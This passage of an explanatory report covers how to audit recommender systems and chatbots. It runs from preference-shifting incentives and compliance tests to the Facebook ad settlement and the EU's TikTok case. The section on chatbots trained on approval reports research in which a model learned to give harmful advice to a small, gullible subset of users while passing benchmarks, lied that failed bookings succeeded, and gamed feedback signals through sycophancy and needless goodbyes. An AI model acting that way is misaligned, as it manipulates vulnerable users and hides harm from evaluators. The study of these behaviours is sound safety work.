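Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a *critical capability level*, a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the framework's four risks as manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists manipulation under misuse.

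In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but set no threshold for persuasion because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

Both OpenAI's and Google's positions have some merit. The field experiment suggests that harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people it reaches, which a company can observe only after release. But by then people are already using the model, and testing it before release can at least show what it will do when it has a hidden goal. Neither approach covers someone who adds a reward model to a small open model and runs it on their own computer.

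## Testing whether a system gains by changing its users

A recommender system can gain from changing people's tastes even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a platform has two topics, A and B. Posts about A get 0.5 clicks each on average. The first post about B that a user sees gets 0.4, but it gives the user a taste for B, so the next one gets 0.9.

A system that maximises the next click will show A, but one that maximises clicks over two posts will show B twice, because that gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks and showing A twice gets 1.0. By the user's original tastes, B is the worse choice, worth only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for two showings.

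The software doesn't need any concept of taste to find this. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn the most reward over time. Over ten posts, B earns 8.5 clicks and A earns 5, so after enough users the program would record more clicks for B and show it more often. It doesn't need to look far ahead either, because B earns more reward as long as a click on the second post counts for more than a quarter as much as a click on the first. The system's estimates can be perfectly accurate here, unlike in the feedback loop described earlier.

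### Hidden incentives and user tampering

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training will find an opportunity like this. A program trained only on the next click can't detect B's later payoff, so the incentive stays hidden, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

In one of their tests, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but lost the program a full point on the next move. Programs trained only on the immediate reward defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more later, even though the reward for each move had not changed.

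A company could do something similar by accident. If it trains several rankers on next clicks and keeps whichever does best in a month-long A/B test, it may select one that changes its users.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Selecting the best programs made predictions more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs with more than 60% accuracy, so a test on a weak prototype could miss it. The researchers tried moving programs between separate groups of users, so that no program could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple games but not in the news recommender.

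Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named this problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define a system as exploiting user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people want. An auditor with a simulator can train the system with and without this effect and compare the results. Each version needs several training runs, because two runs can differ by chance.

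In one simulation, a program recommended 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article made the user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a maximum of 75%.

The program learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter identifying the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposite side, and the second half showing what the user now liked even more. The program lost about 0.3 clicks for each right-wing article it showed. If seven of them raised the click rate from 40% to 75%, it would lose 2.1 clicks but gain about 5 over the last 15 articles.

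The strategy got only about as many clicks as a much simpler program, which recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with the most successful source. The simpler program too may have polarised some users, though by chance.

Making a system look only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the site less. Only a system that looks further ahead will take that loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer-term optimisation.

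### Estimating the change before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a new ranking policy before real users see it:

1. Collect records of what users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model that infers each user's preferences from those choices and predicts how the next recommendation will change them.
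3. Simulate the same users under the new policy and under a baseline.
4. Take the items users chose under the new policy, and score them by the tastes it produced and by the baseline tastes.

The gap between the two scores is the engagement that comes from changing people:

excess = Σ (value of chosen item by tastes under the policy − value of the same item by baseline tastes)

The study uses two baselines: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would develop if the recommendations were random. To discourage excess, it trains the system on all three scores:

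objective = value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by random-feed tastes

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set how strongly the system should avoid changing people. In the two-step example, a random feed would show B first to half the users. With the tastes they would have after that feed, users would therefore value B at 0.65 on average at the second step.

| Scored by | A twice | B twice |
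| --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes under the policy | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Initial tastes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Random-feed tastes | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **3.0** | **3.15** |

B still wins. Its excess is 0.5 against initial tastes but only 0.25 against random-feed tastes, because the random feed causes some of the same change. If ν₂ stays at 1, A wins only when ν₁ exceeds 1.75. An auditor who treats a random feed as harmless may therefore approve a policy that an auditor using initial tastes would reject.

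Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These are the average scores when they trained and judged each policy using the true preferences:

| Scored by | Next step, no penalty | Long term, no penalty | Next step, penalty | Long term, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes under the policy | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
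| Random-feed tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Total** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **12.90** | **16.05** |

Without a penalty, long-term optimisation produced 31% more engagement than next-step optimisation, but it recommended items that users would have found worthless by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty fixed this and reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this a slight loss, though a company that depends on engagement probably wouldn't consider it slight.

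A real auditor would have to rely on the trained model instead of the true preferences. In the simulation, that model ranked the long-term policies correctly but overestimated the worst one's score. The unpenalised policy scored −1.09 by random-feed tastes, but the model's estimate was +2.05. The method is therefore better suited to comparing two policies than to checking one against a fixed limit.

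### How far to trust a simulated user

The audit infers preferences from behaviour that the platform has already influenced. Someone who clicks on more angry posts may have come to like them, or may be having a bad month. The audit's model needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and a wrong assumption can make it infer the wrong preferences. In the simulation, a somewhat wrong assumption did little damage and also made the model worse at predicting choices, which can warn auditors of the problem. But two models can predict the same clicks while inferring different preferences, so surveying some of the users as well is worthwhile.

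The records also come from old policies, and a new policy may change users in ways the data don't cover. A platform that has tried many different rankings has better data for testing a new policy than one that has always used the same kind.

A more basic objection is that a simulation's assumptions can determine its result. Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulation so that every article shown at the top of the feed increased interest in its topic. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarise people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing preferences would increase the system's reward. These studies show that a system can learn to gain by changing its users when the setting allows it, but not how often real feeds allow it.

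Different assumptions about users can reverse the result. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated people who kept consuming at the same rate ended up with opinions that closely resembled their recommendations, while those who steadily cut back kept their original opinions. Real people may do some of both. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users said they chose what to consume strategically.

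An auditor should run the simulation with several models of users and report which results hold in all of them. To test the simulator, the company can also give the auditor the set-up of an old A/B test and withhold the outcome until the auditor has used the simulator to predict it. If the prediction is wrong, the simulator is weak evidence about how future experiments would turn out.

### Chatbots trained on approval

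A chatbot trained on users' ratings can also raise its ratings by influencing the people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model had been safety-trained and behaved well in nearly all the tests.

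At first, the researchers made every user reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

In the next experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged when the profiles didn't say this.

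The researchers decided that some users would reward harmful advice, so the study can't show how many real people would. But they didn't program the chatbot to look for such users; it learned to target them from training on ratings alone.

This behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users were susceptible and the chatbot gave all of them harmful advice, about 36% of random samples of 50 conversations would still include none of those users. The model that targeted 2% of users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A better test would send the same request with different user profiles, much as a sock-puppet audit varies one attribute at a time. The profiles should resemble those in the training data, which usually only the company has.

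The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking customers out of booking instead.

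According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are more common among its top-scoring answers than among its answers overall. A company can check for this before training. If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user but 40% of its top-scoring answers do, stronger training on those scores will probably increase flattery.

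Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on ratings, though the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models. An auditor who wants to attribute sycophancy to ratings should test the model before and after that training.

### Evidence from deployed systems

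Meta has trained a chatbot on approval and tested it on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how the company trained Llama models to earn heart reactions, which users of its Meta AI chatbot gave to about 0.1% of messages. Three versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
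| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more vulnerable.

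The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because Meta randomised users but calculated the p-value as if each message were independent.

This experiment shows a chatbot exploiting a feedback signal, but not changing what its users wanted. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a similar case. Four employees said that users were more likely to come back daily to the version that did best in A/B tests, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory is worth auditing because it could supply the personal details needed to target users.

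*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully deployed video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on users' responses. In an A/B test, training on these responses raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a model's predictions of them. According to the report, real responses are harder to game because they directly reflect what users prefer. Using them removes the prediction model's errors, but not the incentive to change users in the two-step example, where the extra clicks on B are real. Watch time could rise because the system matched people's tastes better or because it changed those tastes.

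The 2023 experiment on X found that people who switched the algorithm on later followed more conservative activists, so a feed can probably change what people later choose to see. The experiment didn't test whether X gained from this change, or whether training had led the algorithm to cause it.

To test whether it gains by changing its users, a platform could randomly assign some users to a ranker trained for long-term engagement and others to one trained on next clicks. After several months, it would give both groups the same feed, including some randomly chosen posts. If the groups still chose differently, the rankers had changed users' tastes or habits. If the long-term group also engaged more with the same posts, the platform had gained from the change.

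### Whose preferences count

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether a change was bad. If topic A in the two-step example is pop music and topic B is jazz, the user learns to enjoy jazz. The numbers would be the same if B were conspiracy videos, but most people would object to that change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences a system should serve and find a serious weakness in each.

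Judging a system by its users' initial preferences protects them from changes they never asked for, but it also counts learning as a loss. A therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question. This standard also doesn't guarantee that the system will leave people as they were. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original wish would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

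The case for judging by later preferences is that people often understand their own interests better in hindsight. But by that standard, any change that leaves the person satisfied is acceptable. Showing B twice is worth 1.8 clicks and showing A twice is worth 1.0, both judged by the tastes the user ends up with. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up happy with fast food.

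A third approach is to judge by what the person would want with good information and time to think. This could allow the jazz and rule out the conspiracy videos. *Position* (2026) makes the related argument that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests. But somebody has to decide what counts as good information and enough thought, and a company can choose the answer that suits it. Asking people what they want when they are away from the feed helps, though stated preferences also have faults, as the Twitter survey showed.

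Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the change, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. A good maths tutor might pass. But a policy fails if even one version would rate it lower, so in many cases the rule allows no action at all.

It makes sense for an auditor to score a policy by both users' initial preferences and their later ones. If the two scores agree, the auditor doesn't have to choose between them. If they disagree, the auditor should report both and find out what kinds of influence users want, preferably by asking them before the system can change their answers. For example, someone who signs up for a language course has asked for new abilities and perhaps new tastes, but someone who opens a video app to pass ten minutes probably hasn't.

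## Turning findings into a standard and a verdict

Even if an audit establishes that a platform's feed shows 56 toxic posts per 1,000, compared with 40 in a chronological feed, people can still disagree about whether the platform has done anything wrong. To settle that, someone must decide how large a difference is acceptable and how sure the auditor must be before reporting a breach.

Rules about content or procedure avoid this question, because they don't refer to results at all. These invented rules against sex discrimination in housing adverts show the difference:

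| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector checks | How discrimination could survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | No advert may exclude tenants by sex | The wording of adverts | The platform shows a neutral advert mostly to men |
| Process | Advertisers may not choose an audience by sex | The options in the advertiser's menu | The ranking model picks mostly men anyway |
| Outcome | Women's share of an advert's views must be within 10 points of their share of the intended audience | Who saw the advert | The platform shows the advert to fewer men and to no more women |

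A company can usually tell in advance whether it complies with a content or process rule. With an outcome standard, it has to measure the result, and because measurements vary by chance, the standard needs a statistical test.

### A compliance test for feeds

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a test for rules that require a platform to treat certain inputs alike. An input is everything the algorithm receives about a user and the available posts. The audit has five steps:

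1. The auditor picks two inputs that should lead to similar feeds, such as the same user with and without a stated sexual orientation.
2. The platform's algorithm produces a feed for each. The auditor needs the feeds but not the code.
3. The auditor compares what a reader could conclude from each feed. Two feeds with no posts in common might still leave a reader with the same view of a vaccine.
4. The auditor sets a false-alarm rate, which is the chance of failing a platform that complies. This determines how different the feeds must be for the platform to fail.
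5. The auditor repeats the test on many pairs of inputs.

For the comparison, Cen and Shah imagine a reader who learns as much as possible from every post. If even that reader would draw similar conclusions from both feeds, real readers, who pay less attention, probably would too.

Suppose a law covers job adverts and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women in the share of adverts for well-paid jobs. The auditor records 400 job adverts for each sex, using accounts that are otherwise identical, and about half the adverts are for well-paid jobs. The platform fails if

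measured gap > tolerance + z × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ m)

where p is the overall share of well-paid jobs and m is the number of adverts per sex. The value of z depends on the false-alarm rate, and is 1.64 for a rate of 5%. In Cen and Shah's own version the tolerance is zero, so the false-alarm rate does all the work.

| False-alarm rate | Measured gap needed to fail | Chance that a platform with a true gap of 15 points passes |
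| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10.8 points | 12% |
| 1% | 13.2 points | 31% |
| 0.1% | 15.9 points | 60% |

Wrongful accusations are fifty times rarer at the strictest false-alarm rate than at the loosest. But at the strictest rate, a platform with three times the permitted gap passes more often than it fails.

The auditor can reduce both kinds of error by collecting more adverts. With 1,600 adverts per sex, this platform would pass even the 0.1% test less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that the adverts are independent, so they should come from many accounts.

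The right false-alarm rate depends on what happens after a failed test. In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), a failed test means the auditor should investigate the platform for a possible violation. A 5% rate may be reasonable for starting an investigation, but a fine would justify a much lower rate. An auditor who tests 100 independent pairs at 5% should expect a fully compliant platform to fail about five of them. Ten or more failures would be suspicious, since chance would produce that many less than 3% of the time.

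Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, compare a user's feed with that user's own baseline, such as their chronological feed. The standard depends on each person's choices, so no official has to define good content. They acknowledge that someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories, and a platform that stayed close to it would keep supplying them. They therefore recommend using the test alongside other regulation.

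Neither test measures harm. A platform that sent every teenager 120 dieting videos a week would be treating them all alike.

### Housing adverts on Facebook

Facebook's housing adverts are the fullest example so far of a measured difference becoming a numerical legal standard. In March 2019 the company settled with civil-rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from choosing audiences by age, sex or postcode for housing, job and credit adverts. Within weeks, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their colleagues published an audit that showed why this process rule wouldn't be enough.

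The team bought Facebook adverts with identical target audiences and varied only the content of the adverts. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. The audiences for housing adverts differed by race. Facebook didn't report race, so the team used lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred the racial makeup of each advert's audience from Facebook's location figures.

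The team also ran adverts with images so faint that people saw a blank space, though software could still read them. The skew remained, so viewers' reactions to the picture couldn't explain it. Facebook's software was using the image itself to predict who would be interested.

A job advert's skewed audience might still reflect who is qualified. To test this, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann compared adverts for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivering for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. They found that Facebook's delivery still skewed by sex in line with each company's existing workforce, but found no such skew on LinkedIn.

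The US Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022 and settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. The penalty was trivial for a company of its size, but Meta also had to change how it delivered housing adverts.

Once enough people have seen a housing advert, Meta's Variance Reduction System estimates the make-up of that audience by sex and race and compares it with the make-up of everyone the advertiser made eligible to see the advert. It then adjusts the advert's bids to bring the two closer together. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so the race figures contain errors that are mostly absent from the figures for sex.

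"Variance" here means the smallest share of views that would have to move between groups for the actual audience to match the eligible audience. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and get 38% of the views, the variance is 12%. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set targets for the end of 2023. Variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

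An advert can meet a single limit like this even when it reaches far too few people in a small group. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 17% Hispanic and 8% other, and these groups get 66%, 9%, 16% and 9% of the views. The variance is 7%, so the advert passes, although Black users' share of views is 40% below their share of the eligible audience.

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse verified compliance by checking how Meta sampled eligible users, estimated race, counted views and calculated variance. These checks were much more specific than confirming that Meta had a fairness policy. But disaggregated data were unavailable for the first period, so Guidehouse supplemented its analysis with synthetic data.

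In a 2025 outside evaluation, Imana, Korolova, Heidemann and Zeyu Shen found that the system reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget bought less exposure. They also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing an advert five times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to five women. A platform can also comply by showing an advert to fewer men instead of more women. If 700 men and 300 women would have seen an advert and the platform cuts the men to 300, the variance falls from 20% to zero, but no more women see it.

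Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay for outside verification. An extension looks unlikely because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The settlement covered one kind of advert and had one main measure. The DSA covers far more but contains few numbers. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit under Article 37 and offer a feed option that doesn't use profiling under Article 38.

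"Effective" in Article 35 refers to an outcome, but the law doesn't specify how much risk a platform may leave in place or set a standard of proof. Solarova and colleagues, in their review of audit reports, note that the Commission's audit rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. That leaves the auditor to decide what to test.

In principle, auditors can test a great deal. Panigutti and colleagues point out that companies have to give them meaningful access to algorithms and testing environments, which outside researchers almost never get.

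### What the first auditors did with that access

Solarova and colleagues compared the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. They used very different evidence for the same duties:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
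| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in sorting minors from adults, without figures | Accepted users' stated ages | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
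| Don't target adverts using sensitive data | Checked the list of targeting options | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a filter for forbidden keywords |

None of the three checks in the last row would detect a model that infers someone's illness from their viewing history and uses it to choose adverts.

TikTok received less favourable conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube received positive ones even though no supporting figures were published. Solarova and colleagues worry that the system rewards auditors for overlooking their own limits. Four reports from two firms aren't enough to establish that, and the confidential versions may contain more detail. Still, the pattern would give a platform a reason to prefer the less candid firm.

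The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard that relies on techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking that a control works on the day of the test. This is sensible for a payroll system, where a control that works in March will normally work in April. It is less reliable for a recommender system, which may retrain on new data in between.

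The companies also helped define the terms of their own audits. Platforms must make the choice of feed "directly and easily accessible". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Snap took "easily accessible" to mean available to all users, Pinterest described a pop-up and one click, and TikTok's definition is blacked out in the public report. X's auditor cut back its planned testing because experts it needed were unavailable.

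The Institute considers YouTube's before-and-after comparison the strongest method in these audits. Solarova and colleagues object that the auditor didn't report how much the recommendations changed. Both are right, because checking the recommendations is better than checking a settings menu, but a setting that changes only one video in a hundred would still pass a test for "influence". The test with cloned TikTok accounts described earlier was far more useful because it measured what percentage of the next 200 videos each user action removed.

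### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission can act without waiting for an auditor to find a problem. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

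The Commission found that TikTok did not properly assess how its algorithm can lead people into long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or weight loss, and that its safeguards don't work well enough. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission considers it ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission explains that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026).

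Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said the team had enough information without the exact algorithm.

There is still little public evidence. The Commission has not said how many accounts it used, what share of their feeds was sensitive videos, or what it compared that share with. Officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, a reasonable worry after Meta cleaned up the adverts that Japanese regulators were searching for. TikTok can examine the case file and reply, but outsiders can't yet check the result.

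The cloned-account experiments partly support the Commission, because a rejected topic sometimes came back once an account started watching it again. But they didn't test videos about self-harm or sadness.

TikTok's own documents may be more damaging than the tests. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to permitted videos could harm well-being. TikTok gave this risk and others, such as dangerous challenges, a single rating for "online engagement risks", which it lowered from medium-high to medium after counting its safeguards. Its evidence for the lower rating included removals of rule-breaking videos, but these can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also didn't state in the assessment how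 much repetition it tolerates.

TikTok probably has better data. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review that described a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. A regulator could ask for that specific comparison.

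The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time might not be enough, because the Commission says likes also contribute to the feedback loop. This part of the proposal also sets rules for TikTok's process rather than its results, so TikTok could comply and still show people long runs of dieting videos, unless the regular tests have a pass mark.

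TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that they distort its platform's architecture and that it gives users direct and intuitive control (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The November preliminary findings were the third set against TikTok in 2026. In February the Commission objected to infinite scroll and other features it considers addictive, and asked for effective screen-time breaks. It relied on internal data, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of Digital Services Act*). TikTok promised to challenge those findings. In July the Commission objected that minors can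 make their accounts public, which lets strangers see their videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). An inspector can check the July complaint by opening the settings, but checking the November one requires a judgement about how much repetition is harmful.

### Objections to judging feeds by outcomes

Companies can fairly complain that they don't know what they have to achieve, because the DSA refers to negative effects on mental health but sets no limit on sad videos per day. A precise limit would be hard to set, since a feed with 30% sad videos might be harmless for one teenager and dangerous for another, and platforms differ. A workable compromise is to make each company publish its own limit, explain it and report how often its feeds exceed it. The regulator could then challenge the limit. For TikTok, this would mostly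 mean disclosing a threshold that its dispersion system must already contain.

Freedom of expression is a harder problem, especially in the United States. Cen and colleagues argue that a ban on misinformation would lead cautious platforms to remove innocent posts too, and that courts would probably reject rules about amplification for similar reasons. They think a baseline chosen by the user avoids this, because authors would then lose reach through other people's choices. That argument has been weaker since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

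EU officials answer that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. This is true, but changing the ranking still affects which lawful videos people see, and someone at the Commission chose to test dieting videos rather than football videos. US officials have called the EU's rules censorship and threatened tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. The risk of political steering would be smaller if regulators had to publish the list of topics and the medical reasons for choosing them, and if the remedy gave control to users. For example, a rule that "not interested" must cut any topic by 80% for a month would apply equally to videos about dieting and videos of government ministers.

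Audits may also certify bad systems, because the platform selects and pays the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. Solarova and colleagues call this danger "audit capture". Possible remedies include rotating firms more often and having a public body pay for the audits. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants binding design rules rather than quick fixes. Such rules would be easier to enforce, and the Commission's proposed KIDS Act includes one that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Regulators would still need to measure the effects of the new designs, since Facebook's housing adverts stayed skewed after a ban on targeting options.

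### A checklist for reading an audit report

1. What did the auditor count, for which users and over what period?
2. What was the baseline, and would another reasonable one reverse the result?
3. Did the auditor observe what the system did, or only read documents and check settings?
4. Who paid the auditor and supplied the data, and did any evidence come from a source the company doesn't control?
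5. How many independent accounts or users support the main figure, and how wide is its confidence interval?
6. Who set the pass mark, and did they set it before seeing the results?
7. How often would a system that breaks the rule pass this test?
8. Could the company meet the target without making anyone better off?
9. What has the platform changed since the test?
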